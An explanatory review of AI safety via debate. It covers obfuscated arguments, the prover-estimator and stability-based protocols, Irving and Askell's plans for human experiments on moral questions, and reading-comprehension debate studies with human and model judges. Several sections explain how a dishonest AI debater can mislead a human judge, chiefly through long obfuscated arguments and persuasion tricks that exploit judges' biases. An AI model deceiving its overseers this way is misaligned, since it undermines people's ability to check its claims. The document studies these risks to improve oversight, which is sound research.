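Suppose Alice learns that shifting between meanings loses debates. Her copies now always say that harming people means making them worse off, and she openly defends the view that an act wrongs only the people it leaves worse off. Bob argues that the city wrongs its future residents by leaving them short of water, whoever they turn out to be.

Bob asks about a couple who could conceive now and have a child with a painful illness, or wait a month and have a different, healthy child. Alice says that conceiving the sick child would wrong nobody. She then asks Bob whether parents wrong a child by bringing it into a life that is hard but worth living, when their only alternative is to have no child. Bob says they do. Many people would find both answers difficult to accept, but each follows from the debater's stated view, and the copies give the same answers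 as the originals.

Cross-examination is still useful here because it shows the judge what each view implies. But it produces no contradiction to quote, so the judge has to decide which implication is harder to accept.

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) argued that people's most heated disputes tend to be of this sort, because worldviews are nearly self-consistent. The comment gives the example of an atheist who objects that God would be more complex than the life God is supposed to explain. A Christian who thinks perfection is simple can answer that God is less complex than any living thing, so the objection doesn't expose an inconsistency in the Christian's view.

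### One false step among a thousand

Cross-examination forces a debater to commit to an argument, but the opponent still has to find the flaw. Elizabeth Barnes found this hard when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't say which step failed.

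Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It is too long to check in full, and although both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, neither knows where the flaw is. In their recipe for making one, Alice defends a false claim $F$ by picking a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserting both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. She defends each in the same way with a new statement, so the number of claims doubles every round. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

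If Bob checks one claim at random, he has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. Even 100 checks give him only about a 10% chance. If he honestly tells the judge that each claim is 99.9% likely to be true, he seems to be conceding the debate.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because an honest debater may need one. Suppose Alice's 1,024 claims are all true and a dishonest Bob insists that one is false, without knowing which. The judge sees much the same debate as before, because every claim that anyone checks turns out to be true. To be 90% confident in the whole argument, the judge would have to be about 99.99% confident in each claim, if their errors are independent. The honest arguments in the physics debates were much shorter, with around 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out. Even then, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a claim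 to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

The researchers could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough, or would take enough flaws to overturn, that the debaters could find a flaw by checking steps at random. In complexity terms, limiting the debaters' computing power reduces the reach of debate from NEXP to MA, which covers problems with a proof short enough to write out and check. This is a severe restriction because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI system's reasoning may be short in its own form but far too long to write out in a form people can check.

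### Do long moral arguments have this form?

Philosophers have devised some arguments that look similar, in which every small step seems right but the conclusion seems wrong. Suppose Alice starts with one person who suffers a year of torture. She claims it would be worse for a hundred people to suffer a very slightly milder pain for a year. After a thousand such steps, she concludes that a year of mild headaches for enough people is worse than a year of torture for one. Many people would reject the conclusion but be unable to say which step fails.

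The comparison with mathematics is imperfect. A reliable test can prove that a number has factors even when nobody can find them, so Bob can know that an argument to the contrary is flawed. In the torture example, his only reason to suspect a flaw is that the conclusion seems wrong, and Alice can reply that her argument is a reason to change his mind. Some philosophers would agree with her. The judge therefore can't tell an obfuscated argument from a surprising discovery, and the debaters may not be able to either.

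The argument may also have no single false step. Each comparison might be slightly doubtful, or the first item in a long chain might not be worse than the last, even if each item is worse than the next. The rules that Barnes and Christiano describe let debaters argue about whether a set of claims jointly supports the conclusion, so Bob could raise this possibility. But the judge would then have to settle a question that philosophers still dispute.

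Most philosophical arguments are easier to attack. The argument about the aquifer has two premises, and its opponents can say which one they reject. But an AI system could write much longer arguments. To obfuscate, it would need only claims that are about as likely to be true as false and would support the conclusion if the judge accepted them, and philosophy has plenty of those. The 2019 debates were mostly about physics, so they don't show how often debaters would use this tactic in ethics.

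### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives Bob the easier task of estimating how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into smaller claims, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
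3. Alice picks a claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly.
5. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns a reward proportional to its size. If she was wrong, she loses by the same measure.

Alice also earns rewards during the debate if Bob's probability for a claim doesn't match what his probabilities for its parts imply. These rewards grow each round, so exposing a dishonest Bob in a late round makes up for earlier losses.

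Bob can respond to the argument with 1,024 claims by saying that the conclusion is certainly false and that the flaw is equally likely to be anywhere. He gives each half of the argument a 50% chance of containing the flaw, each quarter 25%, and each individual claim about 0.1%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the claim she picks is almost certainly true. Bob's estimate for that claim is off by only about 0.001, so she earns almost nothing. The paper proves more generally that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. He needs an amount of computation comparable to hers, as long as she breaks each claim into only a few parts.

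But a dishonest Bob can say exactly the same about a true argument. If all 1,024 claims are true, he is completely wrong about the conclusion, yet any claim that Alice picks reveals an error of only 0.001. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose each smaller claim's answer changes with probability at most $\delta$, and the changes may be correlated in any way. An argument is $\rho$-stable if

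$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\delta.$$

A small $\rho$ means a robust argument. This is the definition in the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects an error in an earlier preprint.

| Argument | What would overturn it | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| A drug works because most studies say so, and two-thirds do | Errors in a quarter of the favourable studies | 4 |
| A conclusion needs all ten of its premises | An error in any one of the ten | 10 |
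| A claim holds because most of 99 papers support it, and 50 do | An error in any one of the 50 | 50 |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds the same requirement into a simpler game. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob can win at once by showing that $\rho$ is too high. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and they continue with that one. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies favour a drug when most do not. At least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable must then be unfavourable or flawed, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one. Ten independent picks raise that minimum to about 94%.

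His chances fall quickly when the argument has several levels. With three levels and $\rho = 4$ at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. With $\rho = 50$, the chance is at least 1 in 125,000.

In this game, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average across many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better on these problems, so better rules of this kind alone can't remove the difficulty with unstable arguments.

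### Are moral arguments stable?

Both papers recommend distrusting arguments that work only if many imprecise judgments are exactly right. That seems sensible in ethics too, because if an argument needs ten premises and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, they are all true only about 35% of the time. Rejecting unstable arguments is also safer than accepting them, since it may make Alice lose with a correct argument, but instability doesn't help her win with a false one.

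*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives empirical science and legal arguments as examples where stability should hold, because they combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. It contrasts them with mathematical proofs. Moral arguments can resemble either kind. Alice might defend draining the aquifer because it would lower water bills for poor households, save farms, create jobs and avoid a dam that would flood a valley. If any two of these reasons would be enough, Bob has to defeat three of the four, and $\rho$ is only 4/3. Her earlier argument about harm needs all its premises, but it has only two, so $\rho$ is still only 2. Instability becomes serious in long chains of reasoning and in close decisions, where one more consideration could reverse the answer. People presumably want help most with close decisions.

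The calculation for the aquifer also assumes that two good reasons are enough. Li and colleagues require everyone to agree in advance on how the answers to the smaller claims determine the main answer. Majority rule may be acceptable for drug studies, but in ethics people often disagree about how reasons combine. If the city has promised the water to a neighbouring town, Bob may think that no number of benefits could justify breaking that promise. Alice's argument is stable under her rule, but under Bob's rule the answer depends entirely on one judgment about the promise. Someone would have to choose between the two rules before the debate could start, and that choice would settle much of the moral question.

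Like doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate assumes the final human judgment is correct, so it does not protect against a biased judge. Its guarantee also requires that Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly. This requirement makes sense for a claim about water bills, but it is harder to apply to the claim that an act wrongs only people it leaves worse off.

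## The original proposals for testing debate on value questions

Theory can show what debate achieves if the judge's final decision is right, but researchers need experiments to learn how often it is. OpenAI had left tests on moral questions to future work, and in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell worked out how researchers might run them.

### People in place of the AI systems

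In 2019, AI systems could not hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. One debater argues for the true answer and the other for a false one. Social scientists could run such an experiment without any machine learning, and it would isolate the role of human judgment. AI systems can now debate fluently, but developers still need to know how well people judge debates.

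Irving and Askell put the question for these experiments as "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The word "winning" matters because training reinforces whatever wins. Suppose ten people each play the liar in the same number of debates. Nine win 20% of their debates, while the tenth has found a trick and wins 70%. The honest side wins 75% of the time overall, but an AI system in training would learn the trick.

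More formally, let $w(h,\ell)$ be the probability that an honest strategy $h$ beats a dishonest strategy $\ell$. A simple experiment estimates the average of $w$ over the people who happened to take part. Debate needs at least one honest strategy that beats every dishonest one more often than not:

$$\max_h \min_\ell\, w(h,\ell) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Experimenters can find stronger debaters by letting them practise against each other and keeping the ones who win, but they can't rule out that a better liar exists. People may also dislike lying or have had little practice at it, so experiments are likely to underestimate how well a dishonest debater could do. Irving and Askell worried most about experiments that make debate look safe when it isn't.

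A judge can also undermine the experiment by exploiting the limitations of human debaters. In the game about a hidden photograph of a cat or dog, the judge could give each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The honest debater only has to describe the picture, while the liar has to invent a consistent scene. This would catch most human liars, but an AI system could probably invent details as fast as it could report them.

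### Nine conditions for a useful task

Irving and Askell listed nine conditions for choosing a task, of which the last two are desirable but not necessary. The table shows how the conditions apply to the question of whether future people matter as much as people alive now.

| Condition | Does the question about future people meet it? |
|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | No |
| The false answer is plausible | Both answers are plausible, but nobody knows which is false |
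| The debaters know more than the judge | Yes about population figures and existing arguments; unclear about whether a date of birth matters |
| Neither debater can prove the answer within the length limit | Yes |
| The judge can check some facts | Yes, but perhaps not the ones that decide the question |
| Tone of voice, hesitation and similar "tells" don't reveal the liar | Possible if judges read transcripts |
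| There are enough questions, debaters and judges | Enough people, but no supply of questions with known answers |
| The task involves a known bias (optional) | Yes, such as the effect of the order of cases |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | Yes |

Without a known right answer, experimenters also can't assume that the honest debater is right. In a physics debate, they give one debater the right answer, so the debater who argues honestly is also correct. On the question about future people, two well-informed debaters could sincerely defend opposite answers. The experimenters could tell one of them to argue against their own view, but if the other then won, the result would show only that sincerity helps.

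It's also unclear what it would mean for the debaters to know more than the judge. A moral philosopher knows more objections and distinctions than a layperson, which should help in finding bad arguments. It's harder to say whether this knowledge brings someone closer to the right answer, especially since philosophers' judgments also shift with the order in which cases are presented.

Irving and Askell illustrate the need for checkable facts with a coin toss that both debaters see and the judge doesn't. The debate is useless because the judge can't check either debater's claim. A judge deciding whether a date of birth matters is slightly better off, because the judge has an intuition about it. Whether consulting that intuition counts as checking depends on how far one trusts moral intuitions.

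In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, Askell said that a known answer was essential and a bias was optional. She also noted that several of the conditions conflict. This is a particular problem in ethics, where people often disagree about the answers on the subjects where they are most biased.

### Starting where the answers are known

If developers had an independent source of truth on moral questions, they could train systems on it directly and wouldn't need debate. Irving and Askell therefore proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge doesn't, then moving gradually towards value-laden ones. Askell suggested that developers could also use verifiable questions to vet judges before training.

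Debates between experts are an intermediate step. Specialists in law or ethics could debate a question on which they or their field agree. Irving and Askell call this agreement "only approximate truth" but think it good enough for an informative experiment. For example, two ethicists might disagree about how much weight to give future people but agree that a particular argument for equal weight contains a mistake. One would defend the argument to a lay judge and the other would attack it. This would test fairly directly whether debate exposes unsound arguments, although it would miss any mistake that both ethicists made.

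The final step, to questions on which experts disagree, relies on extrapolation. Success in physics, law and the less disputed parts of ethics would be some reason to trust debate on these questions, but if debate failed on them, the experimenters might never find out. There is also reason to expect debate to do worse on them, because people tend to have stronger feelings about them than about physics problems such as melting ice cubes.

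Irving and Askell hoped that comparisons between sets of debate rules would carry over to moral questions better than absolute scores would. If one set of rules beats another on every kind of verifiable question, it is probably the better choice for moral questions too, even if nobody can say how accurate it is there. This seems right for a rule that stops debaters from changing the meaning of a word, but less likely for a rule that helps by letting the judge look things up.

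### Designs that need only part of the truth

OpenAI suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased, then measuring how the bias changes as a debate grows from one statement to two or three. Experimenters can do this without knowing the right answer, as long as they know of something that shouldn't affect it.

Irving and Askell gave an example based on a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. They randomly gave the résumés white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and employers' response rates differed significantly by name. In the debate version, two debaters would argue about whether to call a candidate back. Nobody knows which candidates deserve a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. The measure is therefore the difference between the callback rates for otherwise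 identical résumés. The following figures are invented:

| How the decision is made | White-sounding name | African American-sounding name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Debate that exposes the bias | 53% | 51% | 2 points |
| Debate that reinforces the bias | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Debate might shrink the gap because an argument based on the name would sound obviously racist, which could put some judges off. It might also widen the gap if a debater found a more respectable way to make the same appeal, such as doubting whether the candidate would "fit in". A large gap shows that something is wrong with the decisions, but unsound decisions can also produce a small gap. The coin toss, for example, produces none, though it involves no reasoning about the candidates. Unlike the employers in the original study, judges would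 also know they were in an experiment, so they might be more careful.

The same design could work for other moral questions if people agree that some feature is irrelevant. In a debate about whether to build a sea barrier or a clinic, experimenters could change the name of the city or the order in which they describe the projects. They couldn't change the victims' dates of birth, because the debaters disagree about whether those matter. The design can therefore show that a verdict depends on details that people agree are irrelevant, but it can't settle the dispute.

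Another proposal was to test whether people show fewer known biases in choosing between gambles after a debate than when they choose alone. Erev and colleagues had described a family of gambles, defined by 11 numbers, that reproduces 14 of these biases, and a computer can generate new examples from it. One of Irving and Askell's examples offers a choice between \$2 for certain and a gamble that pays \$1 with 40% probability and \$3 otherwise. The gamble is worth $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.2$ dollars on average.

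Simple gambles may make poor debates, because an honest debater can write out the whole calculation and leave the liar with nothing to say. Taking the certain \$2 also isn't clearly a mistake, since someone might reasonably give up 20 cents on average to avoid risk. It would be a better sign of bias if a person's choice changed when the experimenters reworded the gamble. If debate removed such inconsistencies, it would improve the person's reasoning in one respect, but it wouldn't show how much risk the person ought to accept, which is a value question.

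OpenAI also suggested two checks that could be used on any question. The first is to ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the last statement still reverses that opinion, the debate was too short or isn't working. The second is to hold the debate twice, switching who speaks first, and compare the results. Speaking order made a large difference in the debates about mystery stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, where judges were right 63% of the time when the debater with the right answer spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. A verdict can pass both checks and still be wrong, because a prejudiced judge may reach the same conclusion early in every debate.

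### Two debates between experts

Irving and Askell describe two informal debates at OpenAI between experts in theoretical computer science. The first was about whether the problem classes P and BPP are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly by following fixed steps, and BPP contains those it can solve quickly if it may also make random choices and accept a small risk of error. The debaters could cite short definitions from Wikipedia. They wrote the transcript with little input from the judge, so that other laypeople could read it later without seeing the debaters' faces.

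The judge who was present picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake.

In the second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia and could lie in everything else they said. The subject was how quickly a quantum computer could determine whether any input makes a given circuit output "true". Red, who was lying, described an algorithm that supposedly takes about $N^2$ steps for a circuit with $N$ inputs. Blue replied that the number of steps almost certainly grows exponentially.

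After several digressions, the dispute focused on one step of Red's algorithm. A quantum computer's state gives each possible result a number called an amplitude. The squares of the amplitudes are probabilities, so they must add up to one. Red said that each step takes a small amount from one amplitude and adds it to another. Blue objected that the squares would then no longer add up to one. For instance, if amplitudes of 0.995 and 0.1 become 0.994 and 0.101, their squares add up to about 0.998. Red answered that a measurement after each step would correct the total, and Blue replied that the contradiction arises before the measurement. The debate then reached its length limit. The judge and the people who later read the transcript all identified the liar.

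Irving and Askell offer the transcript as an example and warn against treating it as data. Askell said in her talk that people seemed to change their minds in the right direction, but that the team had too little evidence to be sure.

The misunderstanding in the first debate could easily happen in ethics. One judge might take "future people matter as much" to mean that their deaths are equally bad, and another that governments should spend as much on them. Letting the judge ask questions would help. The ending of the second debate would be harder to reproduce in ethics. Red told the judge not to trust ordinary intuitions about quantum physics, and Blue replied that the judge's intuition was right in this case. The judge didn't have to choose between them, because the argument moved on to a calculation. A debater can just as easily tell a judge not to trust an intuition about future people,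 but there may be no calculation that lets the judge avoid choosing.

### Choosing and training judges

Irving and Askell wanted experiments to test how well ordinary people judge debates, whether researchers can pick out the better judges, and whether training or teamwork improves their judgment. They also asked whether some subjects or styles of argument are easier to judge. Their model was the Good Judgment Project, in which Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability still improved forecasts a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in a similar way.

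Tetlock could identify good forecasters because events eventually proved them right or wrong. Moral questions have no such check, but researchers could compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts or of people who had more time to think. Comparing judges with each other would favour those with popular opinions, and comparing them with experts would favour those who share the experts' opinions. Comparing them with people who had more time seems best, since it is closest to reflective equilibrium, but more time may also just let people find better defences of what they already believed. Irving and Askell say that researchers may exclude poor judges as long as this doesn't create too much bias. In ethics, that could mean excluding a moral view along with the people who hold it.

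A safer way to select judges might be to test for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether you already accept its conclusion. OpenAI cites a 1997 study by Stanovich and West, which found that people's cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict this bias. Scoring such a test requires only the rules of logic. Suppose the premises are that lying is right whenever it prevents a death and that a certain lie would prevent one. A judge who believes that lying is always wrong should still agree that the premises imply this lie is right. Someone who can't see this will probably struggle to judge either side's arguments about lying.

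OpenAI also cites research suggesting that time pressure may increase belief bias, though the findings conflict. In a 2011 experiment it cites, strong negative emotions reduced the bias, so judges may not do best when debaters stick to calm, factual statements.

Judges who pass tests in logic or physics are useful for value questions only if their ability carries over to ethics. Irving and Askell considered such transfer necessary for trusting debate on questions that have no independent source of truth. Carro and colleagues have since tested a related ability, whether people can apply what they learn from a debate. People read a debate about one scientific claim and were then asked about another claim on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. The experiment did not test whether good judges in one field are also good in another.

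### Declining to answer

Irving and Askell would have AI systems decline to answer the kinds of questions that people judge badly, and would likewise leave lasting disagreements to further deliberation. They argue that waiting for more information is usually safe, but not for a driver whose brakes have failed and who has to swerve one way or the other. Many moral choices fall between these two cases. A city that delays deciding whether to build a sea barrier may lose little in the first year, but after thirty years it has in effect decided not to build one.

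In OpenAI's version, a debater can win by arguing that the question can't be settled. When Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob can defeat this by naming an advantage of Bali that clearly outweighs anything in Alaska's favour. On the question about future people, Alice could say that the answer depends on a disagreement that no argument in the debate will resolve, and Bob would have to produce an argument that resolves it. The rule is appealing because it rewards debaters for describing the dispute honestly.

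However, the judge has to set a sensible standard of proof. If it is too high, Alice can win every debate by pleading ignorance, which makes the method useless. If it is too low, the debaters will pretend to settle questions that they can't. OpenAI notes that developers would notice the first problem but might not notice the second. The second is more worrying on value questions, because a judge with strong opinions may want to hear a confident answer.

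### What researchers have tested since

In the first stage of Irving and Askell's plan, the experimenters know the answers to the questions being debated. The 2019 physics debates, which Barnes and colleagues say followed from the call for research on people, belong to this stage, as do later all-human debates about reading passages, including those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still describes experiments on whether people are good enough judges as a key need, and UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists people's "moral blind spots" among the sources of error that researchers have yet to deal with.

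Nobody seems to have published a debate version of the résumé experiment, and it is less clear whether anyone has tried the gambles. The mystery-story study in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* comes closest to the proposed tests of bias, and it cites Irving and Askell's call for such work. A language model wrote debates about who had committed a crime, and 369 people each judged one. In most debates, one side tried to exploit a bias by returning to information the judge had seen early on, using logical fallacies, using jargon or arguing at length. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that did this (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

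This shows that such devices can sway judges in a debate, but not whether debate makes people more or less biased than they would be alone, because no group judged the stories without a debate. The researchers also left the opponent's statements unchanged when they added a device, so the opponent could not point it out. Only 30% of the judges who saw a device could tell which side had used it. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the rest chose it 63% of the time. An opponent who pointed out the device might also have made judges less likely to choose that side, although the judges who noticed it unaided may have been more careful to begin with.

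## Experiments with human judges on reading-comprehension questions

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers who tested debate with human judges mostly used questions about short stories. The first two experiments found no benefit, and the next two found a sizeable one. Story questions meet most of the conditions that Irving and Askell set for a useful task, including a known answer, but they meet them through features that questions about values largely lack.

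### A story the judge can't read

The questions come from QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, many of them old science-fiction stories. One story is about people trapped on an alien ship, and a question asks what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, while a wrong answer says to bounty hunters instead. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but someone who had only skimmed it might not know that.

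The debate experiments use hard questions, which most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the story but careful readers get right. Each debater defends one of two answers, either the one marked correct or a wrong one that earlier readers found tempting. In the later experiments, the debaters can read the story and the judge can't. This information asymmetry stands in for the greater knowledge that a future AI system might have. Because the stories are fiction, judges can't rely on what they already know. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges' opening estimates were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

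Quotations give the judge something to check. Software compares each quotation with the story and marks it as genuine if the words match. A debater can pick misleading passages or misdescribe them, but can't make them up. If one debater claims that bounty hunters are waiting, the other can ask for the line that mentions them.

### Two experiments that found no benefit

For the earliest of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and one to three quotations. The writers produced 2,944 arguments, half of them for wrong answers, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their side.

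The judges, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story. They answered some questions with the story alone, some with quotations added, and some with both quotations and arguments. Quotations improved their accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

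Workers were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, although length was not significantly related to which answer was right. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading.

The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) they had ten writers add a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16, who had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. When these judges saw only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%.

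The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly vanished when the researchers changed the scoring so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Poor writing seems unlikely to explain the result, because raters gave the arguments an average of more than seven out of ten. An experiment with 16 judges could easily miss a small benefit, but the results leaned slightly against one.

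### Skilled debaters against a lone consultant

The positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* came from a group at New York University that included some of the same researchers. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges never saw the story. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

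After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be right. If a judge ended with probability $p$ on the marked answer after choosing to continue $t$ times, the score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. A judge who continues three times and ends at 90% scores about −0.30 if that confidence is in the right answer and about −3.47 if it is in the wrong one. Judges therefore did best by reporting their true confidence and stopping when another round was unlikely to change it.

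Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies ($p = 0.04$). The researchers estimated that even someone who read the whole story would agree with the marked answers only about 92.5% of the time, so accuracy in debates was fairly close to that level. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges in consultancies scored −1.24 on average, so they would have done better by reporting 50% confidence immediately.

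The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal decisive evidence that an opponent could have quoted. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater overlooked useful evidence, which contributed to 46% of the wrong verdicts. In a third of those verdicts after debates, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after a change of mind.

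The comparison was not well controlled, because the researchers added consultancy about four months after they started collecting debates, and the participants changed over time. They partially checked whether this affected the result, but with a $p$-value of 0.04, the result needed repeating.

They also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no benefit from debate over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of its 87 debates and 80% of its 76 consultancies. GPT-4 debated poorly, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was even worse at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one and 60% when a human consultant defended the wrong one.

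### More persuasive debaters, more accurate verdicts

Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported a clear benefit from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. To make GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive, they had it write 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which couldn't see the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The debates had three rounds and at most 900 words in total.

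The team recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, choosing them for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Selecting them by accuracy would have required knowing the answers, which a developer supervising a superhuman system might not know. In the main test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy. In a separate test on 24 other questions, judges who saw no arguments or quotations were right 60% of the time.

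Debate's lead over consultancy was clear when judges only read a transcript ($p = 0.001$) and less certain when they could ask questions ($p = 0.048$). Asking questions didn't make judges more accurate in debates. Their confidence was informative, though. They were right 94% of the time in the 65% of transcript debates where they were at least 75% confident.

It isn't obvious why AI debaters succeeded here after failing a few months earlier. Better selection of arguments probably helped, but it can't be the whole reason, since debate also beat consultancy in a preliminary trial with a version of GPT-4 that lacked this improvement. The prompts and rules also differed between the two studies.

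The title of the paper refers to a further experiment with model judges. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength from four language models, had them debate one another, and rated them as chess players are rated. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Each debater also received separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters were generally more persuasive with the right answer, and the gap widened as their overall ratings rose.

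When two copies of the same debater face each other, this gap determines how often the judge is right. In an invented example, a weak debater is 100 points better when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, so the judge is right 64% of the time. With a stronger debater whose gap is 200 points, the judge is right 76% of the time, even though this debater is also better at defending wrong answers.

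With consultants, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the researchers selected harder for persuasiveness, because consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that chatbot training had already made the models good at arguing for the truth, which left more room to improve at lying. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore made verdicts more accurate only when the models had an opponent, which is the strongest evidence here for preferring debate to approval-based training.

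Other research on one-sided persuasion gives little reason to hope that people will believe the truth when no opponent challenges the persuader. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true and false claims from AI systems were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own answer. True claims had an advantage mainly with people who were already confident of the right answer, and the advantage was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones. Judges who have never read the story lack that confidence.

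The results with human judges only roughly supported the trend that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate judgments. Human judges were less accurate with the less persuasive debaters, built from Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4-Turbo. But the Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 debaters produced very similar results even though model judges had rated them 139 points apart, which suggests that people and models don't find the same things persuasive. Picking the best of 16 attempts is also a much milder form of optimization than training a model to win.

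### Why the early results differed

| Study | Judge's access to the story | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Same quotations, no arguments | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | Same quotations, no arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | None | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
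| Khan and colleagues, human judges | None | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |

Judges in the two early experiments could look for the answer themselves, and those who found the decisive passage had little need of a debater. In the later experiments, judges depended on the debaters for all their evidence, so debate could help them more.

The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add for judges who already have quotations from both sides. The later studies compared giving judges both sides' arguments and quotations with letting them hear from one side or neither. The later evidence agrees with the early experiments on what arguments add to quotations. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate as a judge when it read only quotations, less accurate when it also read the arguments, and least accurate when it read only the arguments.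 Human judges also seem to have relied more on quotations, since 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mostly on them.

Competition probably helped mainly because each side had a reason to show the judge passages that the other side would have left out. A judge can benefit from this without following a chain of reasoning or recognising a good objection. A longer exchange may have mattered less than it seemed to in 2022, because Khan's model judges did best after only one or two rounds. This explanation remains tentative because none of these studies tested the differences separately with human judges.

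### Removing the hidden text

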